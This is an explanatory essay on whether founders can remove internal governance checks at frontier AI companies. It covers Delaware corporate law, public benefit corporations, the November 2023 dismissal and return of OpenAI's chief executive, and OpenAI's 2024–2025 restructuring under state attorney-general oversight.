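# Whether founders can remove the internal checks on frontier AI companies, and what such a removal would signal

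## How an AI company is controlled, and how a check on its founders can be lost

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few, most prominently OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have given part of the power over the business to people with no financial stake in it, and have written a public mission into their founding documents. These arrangements are internal checks, meant to hold the company to its stated mission. The founders who set up these checks often still run the company, so it matters whether they could also remove them. That depends partly on company law and partly on which people the company could not do without.

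### Stockholders, directors and the charter

Most American startups are incorporated in Delaware. Stockholders elect the board of directors, normally once a year. The board directs the business and hires and fires the chief executive and other senior officers. Directors generally cannot remove one another, because only stockholders hold that power, according to *Avoiding Tripwires*, a guide by the law firm Thompson Hine.

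The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the company's founding document. It sets the classes of stock, the votes each class carries and how the company chooses its directors. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, part of an online law textbook, compares it to a constitution. The company can amend the charter at any time, but only with the board's approval.

Shareholders' voting power need not match their ownership. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* sets a default of one vote per share but lets a charter give some shares more votes or fewer. Companies with dual-class stock do this, usually to keep founders in control after they have sold most of the business. At Fox Corporation, the media company, Class B shares carry one vote each and Class A shares almost none, according to the Delaware Courts. The Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*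 also lets a charter give one class of stock the sole right to elect certain directors, so shares with no claim on profits can elect most of a board.

Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that loyalty means acting in good faith for the company rather than for oneself, and care means making informed decisions. If directors meet both standards, courts will not second-guess them, even when a decision turns out badly. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, Cook (2026) restated that directors of an ordinary corporation may consider other people's interests only as a means to the stockholders' benefit. A board that wants to hold back a profitable but risky model therefore needs to show how doing so would benefit stockholders.

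### Aligning a company with a mission

In AI research, "alignment" usually refers to making a model behave as people intend. Aligning a company means arranging its votes, profits and legal duties so that the people in charge put a stated public purpose ahead of returns. In the law article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss calls the outsiders who receive power under such an arrangement "alignment stewards". Ordinary startups have no such stewards. Their founders control the board at first, and venture capital firms gain seats as they invest. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe these seats as a way for investors to reduce the risk of their investment.

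The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected AI to give the leading developers unprecedented power and thought it might cause a catastrophe (jeanne-s, 2026). But they also needed enormous sums, which mostly come from people who want a return. A normal company could raise the money, but its investors might punish it for refusing to release a dangerous model. A charity could refuse but could not raise enough to build such a model in the first place. OpenAI put a profit-making business under a nonprofit in 2019 and Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, both before the European Union's AI Act and the American state laws on frontier AI safety.

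It is less clear that standard company law stood in the way of safety, since Weiss argues that directors of an ordinary corporation can already give it a great deal of weight if they can plausibly link it to long-term value. Weiss also separates two problems that the special structures address: stockholders who would interfere with a prudent director, and directors who would disregard a public risk. A structure that only shields managers from investors does not restrain a founder who is also the manager.

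Investors use board seats and veto rights to protect their money, so a company that gives such rights to outsiders may also find it harder to raise capital. Investors therefore have a lasting reason to want the check removed, whatever the founders think of it.

### The legal forms

A nonprofit parent is a corporation without stockholders that controls a for-profit business, usually by appointing the business's directors. The nonprofit's own directors must serve its charitable mission, and state attorneys general oversee them. Weiss cites legal scholars who think this oversight is often weak.

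In a purpose trust, trustees hold property, such as voting shares, to advance a stated purpose. An ordinary trust exists to benefit particular people, so a purpose trust is possible only where a statute allows it, as in Delaware.

A safety committee is a group of directors to whom the board delegates safety decisions, sometimes including the power to halt a model's release. It has only the authority that the board's resolution or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) give it, and a board can generally take back what it has delegated. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require such a committee at AI startups.

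A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder or group elects most of the directors. Stock exchanges exempt such companies from some of their governance rules. Delaware law defines a controlling stockholder more broadly, and a holder with a third of the votes can qualify if they also have the power to manage the business.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both PBCs. This duty is hard to enforce because, under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors don't owe it to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or in a listed company the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth,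 can sue to enforce it. As jeanne-s points out, these stockholders have strong financial reasons not to sue.

The first court decision on these duties came only in July 2026, in the *Drakes Landing* case. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, urgently needed cash. Two funds that had already lent it money offered more, on terms that would raise their combined holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one. Cook dismissed the lawsuit that followed. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) concludes that a PBC board has wide protection if it is informed, disinterested and has a rational purpose. The plaintiffs' complaint was mainly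 about money, so nobody has yet tested how a court would treat a claim that directors neglected the mission. But the same protection would apply, which suggests that PBC status does much more to permit a board to favour its mission than to compel it to do so.

### Five routes, and two kinds of removal

A check on founders can disappear in at least five ways:

1. Stockholders vote out the directors who embody the check and elect others.
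2. The company amends its charter or changes its legal form, so that the body loses its rights.
3. Founders and staff threaten to leave, or investors threaten to withhold money, until the body gives way.
4. Founders control who sits on the body, or what its members get to know.
5. Management rewrites the policy that the body enforces.

Votes and charter amendments remove a check formally, through a legal act that usually leaves a record. The other three routes remove it in practice, so that the body keeps its formal powers but can no longer change a decision. The routes can also combine. At OpenAI in November 2023, staff threatened to leave, and the board had new directors within days.

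### A founder with 53% of the votes

A small invented company shows how far votes alone will carry a founder. It has 100 ordinary shares. The founder owns 10 of them, with ten votes each, and other people own 90, with one vote each. The founder's share of the vote is

(10 × 10) / (10 × 10 + 90 × 1) = 100 / 190 ≈ 53%.

So a tenth of the ownership carries a majority of the votes. Suppose the board has seven seats, and the charter gives an independent body a special share with the right to elect four directors. Ordinary stockholders elect the other three.

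The founder picks those three, because the candidates with the most votes win. The founder can't remove the body's four directors without cause, because only the class that elected a director can do that. A general majority might still remove one for cause, which in practice means serious misconduct. Amending the charter is harder still. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires the board to first adopt a resolution proposing the change. A majority of all the votes must then approve it, along with a majority of any class whose special rights it would harm.

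| What the founder wants | What it takes | Can the founder do it alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the three ordinary directors | The most votes cast | Yes |
| Block a charter amendment | Withholding 53% of the votes | Yes |
| Remove one of the body's directors without cause | A vote of the body's own class | No |
| Cancel the body's right to elect directors | Board resolution, majority of votes, consent of the body's class | No |
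| Drop the public benefit from the charter | Board resolution, majority of votes | No, but one of the body's four directors would be enough help |
| Stay on as chief executive against the board's wishes | Four votes on the board | No |

The founder can therefore block changes to the charter but cannot make them. If the charter requires a larger majority for some step, such as two thirds, the founder's 53% is also not enough to lower that requirement, because changing it takes the same two-thirds vote.

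However, the drafting can leave gaps. The body's separate vote protects only the rights of its own class, a narrow reading that the Delaware courts adopted in the Fox case. The public benefit clause is therefore easier to remove than the body's seats, and Delaware's PBC law adds no special vote for giving up PBC status. The rule on class votes also covers amendments but not mergers, so the body can veto a merger only if the charter gives it that power.

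The founder could also weaken the body's control by enlarging the board. Unless the charter fixes the number of seats, the bylaws do, and stockholders can change the bylaws by majority vote. The founder could raise the number from seven to nine and fill both new seats at the next election. The body would still elect four directors, but they would now be a minority. A charter that entitles the body to elect "a majority" of the board, whatever its size, prevents this.

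### When the body stays and its power goes

A founder without the votes to overrule the body may still be able to outlast it, because the four directors can dismiss the founder as chief executive but would then need a company that works without the founder. Weiss calls this kind of power informal control. Investors have it because startups raise money in stages and return to them for more. Large technology firms have it where they supply the computing power. Founders have it when customers, staff and lenders are with the company because of them, and their threat to leave can then be as dangerous as a threat to cut off funds.

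Weiss uses a numerical example to show that even a perfectly public-spirited steward would sometimes give in to an investor's threat. A startup's product has a net value to society of 5, and a safety feature would raise this to 15. The startup is short of cash, and its investor will let it close, an outcome worth 0, unless it releases the product immediately. The steward releases the product without the feature, because 5 is better than 0, and society loses the additional 10. If the product is worth −5 without the feature and 5 with it, the steward lets the company close, and society loses the 5. The threat changes the outcome unless the product would be harmful even with the feature.

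A steward who would rather close the company than accept any avoidable risk could not be pushed into that first release. Weiss thinks such a steward would also be bad for society, because useful products would never appear. The example assumes that the threat is credible and that no other investor will step in, which is a strong assumption for a company that many people want to fund. Still, a lender can gain a lot from good timing. At MPower, two funds sent their revised offer one day before the company had to meet a minimum cash balance. They gained the right to appoint seven directors, and the company now needs their consent to hire or fire managers or to change its corporate documents.

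Founders can also weaken a check less visibly, by influencing who sits on a body and what its members are told. If founders choose the first members, or have a say in who replaces them, they can favour people who are unlikely to object. The usual safeguards are that members hold no equity and choose their own successors, but these do little to keep members informed. Directors see mostly what officers show them, so they may never learn of a worrying test result or vote on it. Delaware law protects directors who rely on officers' reports in good faith, although it also expects them to read critically. Weiss points to a drawback of the checks themselves, which is that well-meaning outsiders with a poor grasp of the technology may make worse decisions than the founders would, either by missing real dangers or by blocking safe products.

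The last route is to change the rules that the body applies. Many AI developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. The framework is normally not part of the charter, so changing it doesn't require a stockholder vote. If management raises the threshold above which a committee may halt a model, the committee keeps its power but has fewer occasions to use it. Requiring the committee's consent to changes would help, provided its members understand what they are agreeing to. This loss is also the hardest to recognise, because a developer that learns more about its models sometimes has honest reasons to raise its thresholds.

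## OpenAI in November 2023: a board that dismissed the chief executive and lost

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and one of its founders. Within five days the board had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors had given up their seats. The directors gave way because nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and the company's largest investor had offered them jobs. No court had overruled the board, and the nonprofit had no stockholders who could outvote it.

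### The board's powers and its six members

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 its directors moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors, beginning with $1 billion from Microsoft. By 2023 Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but the nonprofit's directors still controlled it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, conclude that the directors' only obligation seems to have been to carry out the nonprofit's mission. That mission was to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, that is safe and benefits all of humanity. The subsidiary warned its investors in writing that they could lose their money and would be wise to think of their investment as a donation.

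OpenAI's directors could remove one another, unlike those of an ordinary company. The certificate of incorporation made them the nonprofit's only members and gave them the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, so a majority could expel a minority and choose the replacements. Outsiders had little recourse, because usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the board's duties at a Delaware nonprofit, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

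Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI and had helped found it: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They held no equity in OpenAI. They needed one insider's vote for a majority, and Sutskever voted with them.

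### The case against Altman

Much of what is public about the run-up to the dismissal comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission and lost at trial in 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports. Sutskever testified twice, in a deposition in October 2025 and in court in May 2026.

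According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year. It did not seem feasible until several directors left in quick succession, for unrelated reasons, and the remaining majority was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. Sutskever took his concerns to the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked for screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying, undermining executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them.

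Toner's seat was also in question around this time. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought the article was close to inappropriate for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, the board would have split three to three and could not have dismissed him, so the directors had a practical reason to hurry. Sutskever, however, testified that they rushed because they were inexperienced in board matters.

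### Five days

The four directors told Altman of his dismissal on a video call at about noon on Friday. They also removed Brockman, who was not on the call, as chair. They wanted to keep him as president, but he resigned that day. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) named Murati interim chief executive. The only reason it gave for the change was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in doing their job, and it gave no examples. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left by the end of the day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

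Microsoft, other investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, and OpenAI's senior managers began to press for Altman's return. The managers told the directors that the company would not survive without him and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it could not be the directors' duty to let the company die. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case.

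That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over management of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as more supportive, especially Toner. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner has publicly denied this and says she did not arrange the call. The talks ended almost at once, and Sutskever recalled that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

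On Sunday the directors replaced Murati, who was by then trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. They told staff that dismissing Altman had been the only way to defend the mission. Within hours Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research group.

The staff's open letter followed on Monday, signed by more than nine in ten employees. Fried and Reiter count about 700 of 770 employees, and Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 of 700. The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs for everyone, unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. They called the directors incompetent, rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe, and asked for two new lead independent directors, suggesting Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter,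 and Will Hurd. Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal three days before and now said publicly that he regretted his part in it. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an AI newsletter item.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, but not their board seats. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Taylor joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, joined as a member. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

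The outgoing directors still had some bargaining power because only they could elect their successors. They kept one seat and kept both founders off the new board for a time. The nonprofit also kept all its formal powers, including the power to dismiss Altman again. But the old directors had tried to use that power and failed, so in practice this counts as the removal of an internal check.

### What the directors had not been told

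The fullest public account of the directors' complaints came at the trial, two and a half years later. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, and that she was used to the board not being informed of things (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). ChatGPT gained more than a hundred million users in two months and made OpenAI a household name. Toner also testified that no single event had led to the dismissal, and described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

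The directors could not have weighed the risks of a release they did not know about. Keeping quiet about the launch was different from lying about it, but it shows how little they could supervise. They had full authority over the company but depended on its chief executive to tell them what it was doing.

Murati accused Altman more directly, testifying that he had told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said Altman once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. This was incorrect, and when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

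Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, involving the model GPT-4 Turbo and an opinion that Altman had attributed to Kwon. Sutskever had never asked Kwon about it. He admitted in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had relied on Murati for this and several other claims, including one that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. The memo suggested people the directors might interview, but Sutskever knew of no interviews that followed.

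Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

Taylor and Summers had meanwhile commissioned an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their board seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. That is a reason for some caution, although Sutskever testified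 that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. His testimony also matches the finding about haste.

### Why legal power was not enough

Although the directors could dismiss anyone at OpenAI, they couldn't stop employees from leaving. Most of what the subsidiary owned was of little use without the people who knew how to build and run its models, and those people could easily find work elsewhere. After Microsoft offered to hire them, they could leave together, with the same leaders, for a company that already had the computers they needed.

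OpenAI depended on those computers too. Much of Microsoft's investment is thought to have been credits for its cloud computing service, and Altman had told an interviewer months earlier that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. There is no sign that Microsoft threatened to do so. It had strong reasons to want OpenAI intact, since it owned almost half of the business and its share price fell on news of the dismissal. Hiring OpenAI's staff would have been expensive and a worse outcome for Microsoft. But the offer to hire them only had to be believable to put pressure on the board, and by Monday more than nine in ten employees were prepared to act on it.

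The offer also reduced what the directors could achieve by holding out. In Weiss's example of the steward and the investor, a steward who refuses to give in at least stops the dangerous product, because the startup closes. If OpenAI had closed, its researchers would have continued most of their work at Microsoft, an ordinary listed company with no nonprofit controlling it. Even a director who shared Toner's view of the mission therefore had little to gain from letting the company collapse.

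The directors also failed to win over the people they needed. Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. The staff heard a general charge of poor candour from directors whom few of them knew, while Altman and the senior managers argued the other side. Neither interim chief executive defended the decision, although the directors had chosen both. The directors may have avoided a detailed explanation because it might have exposed Murati as their main source while she was running the company. If so, they had good reason to prepare evidence from other people beforehand.

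### Staff who are paid in shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a more general explanation, in which the staff's own pay set them against the board. It builds on an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about listed companies with a social purpose. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for the shares because it plans to make the company more profitable and more harmful. Each small shareholder knows that their decision will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan tend to sell. The board foresees this and adopts the harmful strategy itself to keep the company independent. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift" and suggest remedies that take power away from shareholders.

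OpenAI took power away from shareholders, but it gave shares in its future profits to its employees and to Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. The Harvard chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders". They want profit for the same reason shareholders do, but they can also halt the company by withdrawing their work or computing power.

Pay in shares also changes an employee's attitude to risk. Someone on a fixed salary gains little if the company's gamble succeeds and may lose their job if it fails, so they have reason to prefer caution. Someone with a large shareholding gains a great deal from success. The fear of losing their job would still make most workers more cautious, but skilled AI researchers can find another one quickly.

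When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff were expecting to sell shares to outside investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier in the year. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have sold for about $2.8 million, ignoring dilution. After the dismissal, investors began to pull out of the sale and considered valuing their existing stakes at zero. The sale went through in February 2024, with Altman back in charge. At the trial, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI confirmed a stake of more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026), and Sutskever put his own at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

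It is harder to tell how far money explains the letter. Sutskever presumably had one of the largest stakes in the company and still set the dismissal in motion. He testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, and that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. An employee who cared only about the mission could have signed for the same reason. Others could have signed because they admired Altman or did not want to stay after their colleagues left. Money was also a reason to sign, so its effect is hard to separate from these other motives. It would help to know whether employees with few shares signed as readily as those with many. The Harvard chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened.

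The argument is more convincing as an explanation of why the board had so few allies. Employees with a share sale pending could lose a fortune in a few weeks of confusion, while those without shares would have had little to lose and might have waited to hear the directors' reasons. It is less clear that the episode shows a drift towards profit, since the directors had not asked anyone to give up a profitable product for the sake of safety.

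The chapter considers two remedies. A company could grant staff extra shares when it meets safety goals, as judged by an outside body. But such awards typically pay out after about three years, while some harms from AI may take much longer to appear, and few people would accept a job whose pay arrives decades later. Alternatively, a company could pay staff in cash and raise the money through debt, such as bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its social goals, but few investors would buy them. OpenAI has said that donations and capped returns could not cover its costs.

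### Was it a sound check?

The directors' defenders can point out that the board did what it was set up to do. Three directors without a financial stake, together with the chief scientist, concluded that they could not oversee the chief executive, and they used the one power that could change this. Two senior executives later supported the substance of their complaint under oath. Soon after the dismissal, Toner said the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. Staff and investors demanded Altman's return before they had seen the evidence, so the quality of that evidence can't have decided the outcome. TIME reported in 2024 that Toner and McCauley had concluded that companies' attempts to regulate themselves would prove unenforceable under the pressure of profit, and had called on governments to step in.

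Fried and Reiter take nearly the opposite view. They argue that directors who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little, and that OpenAI's directors almost wiped out the investors while making the company less safe. For the second claim, they cite the later departures of Sutskever and Murati, who both founded rival companies and whom they count among the more safety-minded leaders. This part of their case is weak. Sutskever testified that he left because he had a new research idea that suited a new company better. Jan Leike, another leader on the safety side, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". His complaint suggests that the company had become less careful, but also that the directors had been right to worry.

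Fried and Reiter more plausibly doubt that directors answerable to investors would have taken such a risk. But such directors would also have been less likely to put the mission ahead of the investors' money, as the nonprofit board was meant to do.

Even without this argument, there is strong evidence that the directors acted carelessly. They relied on an unchecked memo based mainly on information from one executive, gave their largest partner a few minutes' notice, and appointed an interim chief executive who soon worked against them. Much of this evidence comes from Sutskever, who changed sides, still owns a large stake in OpenAI and thinks OpenAI is probably paying his lawyers. But he was criticising his own memo and a process he had helped start, so his admissions deserve some weight.

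It is also unclear whether the board dismissed Altman over safety. Early press reports described a conflict between people who wanted to release products quickly and people who feared the technology. The more direct evidence mostly concerns Altman's honesty and his dealings with colleagues and the board. That is the focus of the board's announcement, Toner's testimony, Sutskever's memo and WilmerHale's findings, none of which mentions a dangerous model that the directors wanted to stop. Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may simply not have liked him.

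Safety had something to do with the dismissal. The directors had no inspectors of their own and learned about risks mainly from Altman and the staff who reported to him. If he misled them, or misled colleagues about whether a model needed a safety review, they could not know how safe OpenAI's models were. Murati's account of the safety board, if accurate, describes this kind of failure. If a board waits to hear of a dangerous model before acting on doubts about the chief executive's honesty, it may never hear of one.

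Distrust of Altman seems the best explanation of why the directors acted, and poor preparation explains much of why their support collapsed within days. They might have lost even if they had prepared better. If they had interviewed the people named in the memo, warned Microsoft earlier, found a successor who agreed with them and given staff two or three documented examples, some employees might have stayed. But Microsoft could still have offered every employee a job, and the share sale would still have been at risk while the dispute lasted. To win, a better-prepared board would probably have needed the support of enough senior researchers to keep the company running, and it would have had to find them without Altman hearing about it.

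## OpenAI from 2024 to 2026: an attempt to end nonprofit control, and the conditions two states imposed

A year after the November 2023 crisis, OpenAI's leaders proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. They gave up the plan in May 2025, under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The restructuring they completed that October let the nonprofit choose the company's directors and veto unsafe releases. These powers are substantial on paper, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

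### The plan to separate the nonprofit from the business

The 2019 structure capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment and gave anything above the cap to the nonprofit. Investors disliked this, and by 2024 they could ask for better terms. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion late that year, the investment would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional company without caps, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The Japanese group SoftBank made part of a $40 billion investment in April 2025 conditional on a similar change, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. The investors could not outvote the nonprofit, but they could make it very expensive for OpenAI to stay under nonprofit control.

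On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan for a new public benefit corporation to run the business and for the nonprofit to hire its own staff to pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the nonprofit would have had no more say in the company than any other minority stockholder. Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the plan, run by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups. The new company's directors would at best have had to balance the mission against stockholders' interests, and OpenAI had not committed to giving the company the same mission. The plan would therefore have formally removed the internal check.

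In April 2025 Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that the nonprofit's directors would breach their legal duty if they gave up control over how OpenAI develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), because that control matters so much to OpenAI's charitable purpose. That purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and building AGI is only a means to that end. If this argument is right, paying the nonprofit a fair price in shares would not have solved the problem, because a rich charity with no say over the technology could not do what OpenAI's founders had set it up to do.

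A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent California's attorney general a separate petition on 9 April. On 5 May, OpenAI conceded the main point by announcing that the nonprofit would keep control. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, said the petition contained serious misconceptions about the company's charitable focus.

Not For Private Gain still objected that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to put the mission first unless the charter says so, whereas the existing subsidiary's operating agreement did require it. The final terms addressed this objection only for decisions about safety and security.

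### Why two states had a say

A state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf when a charity drops its mission, but nobody can when an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation does.

Delaware had this power because OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit there. The state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. OpenAI's founders chose the charitable form in 2015, when they planned to rely on donations, and nine years later they could not end it by a vote alone. Fried and Reiter, who are sceptical of self-appointed guardians,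 also see this charitable origin as the reason OpenAI could not easily discard its guardians.

Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, and worked with Rob Bonta, her Californian counterpart. Either could have sued OpenAI, though they had no vote there. OpenAI needed their written promise not to object, and billions of dollars depended on finishing the restructuring. That probably gave them more bargaining power than their legal case alone would have, since even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could have cost it the money.

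The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the May reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. It has an interest in taking the credit, but the timing fits, and the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, also acknowledges that the two officials helped strengthen its governance. Campaigners helped them, but their effect is harder to isolate.

California signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists what Bonta thought he had obtained: protection for the charitable assets, priority for safety, and OpenAI's commitment to stay in California.

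### The structure since October 2025

The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation started with 26% of its ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft with 27%. Employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N. As long as it holds these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, however small its ordinary shareholding becomes.

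The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which is the full text of the state's agreement, and the company's charter and bylaws divide the main decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who can make it | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appoint a company director | The Foundation's board | Its duty to the mission |
| Remove a company director | The Foundation's board, or a two-thirds vote of stockholders | Stockholders can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months |
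| Dismiss the chief executive | Two thirds of the company's nonemployee directors | The Foundation can replace those directors |
| Create new shares that vote on directors | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | Exceptions for one existing class of shares |
| Change the company's mission or reduce the Class N rights | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice to California's attorney general |
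| Halt the release of a model | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board can change the committee's authority after notifying California |
| End the California agreement | OpenAI and the attorney general together | Neither can do it alone |

Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use the stockholders' right to remove directors against those who take the mission too seriously. That would be difficult. Removal takes 66.7% of the votes, and if each ordinary share carries one vote, stockholders other than the Foundation started with 74%. If the Foundation opposed a removal, about 90% of the other shares (66.7 / 74) would have had to vote for it. New share issues make this easier. In March 2026 investors put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which would have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22% and the required share of the other votes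 to about 86%. Even if stockholders removed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

On safety and security issues, the charter requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. This is much stronger than the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, but the charter doesn't specify how cautious directors must be. A director who sincerely believes that a powerful model will soon cure diseases could vote to release it despite serious risks and still be considering only the mission. OpenAI also hasn't published its view of what counts as a safety or security issue. Lobbying probably doesn't count, although it can affect safety a great deal.

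The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. A contract gives it the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Management therefore can't get around the committee just by raising the thresholds in its safety framework. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as the directors. This access is a sensible precaution after the old board's experience with the launch of ChatGPT, although it helps only if the company's directors are well informed.

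These rights have weak points. The committee's authority comes from a September 2024 Foundation resolution, which the Foundation's board can change after notifying California. The California Department of Justice also accepted that the board may decide to give up the Class N shares. Neither the resolution nor the contract is public.

Before 2025, the nonprofit managed the whole business, but it now has a veto on one set of issues. It gave up its claim on profits above the caps in exchange for its shares and a warrant, a right to further shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain notes that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed over caution. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern, but that is no longer true.

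The company did have to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But because this promise is not in the certificate, it doesn't legally bind the company.

### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

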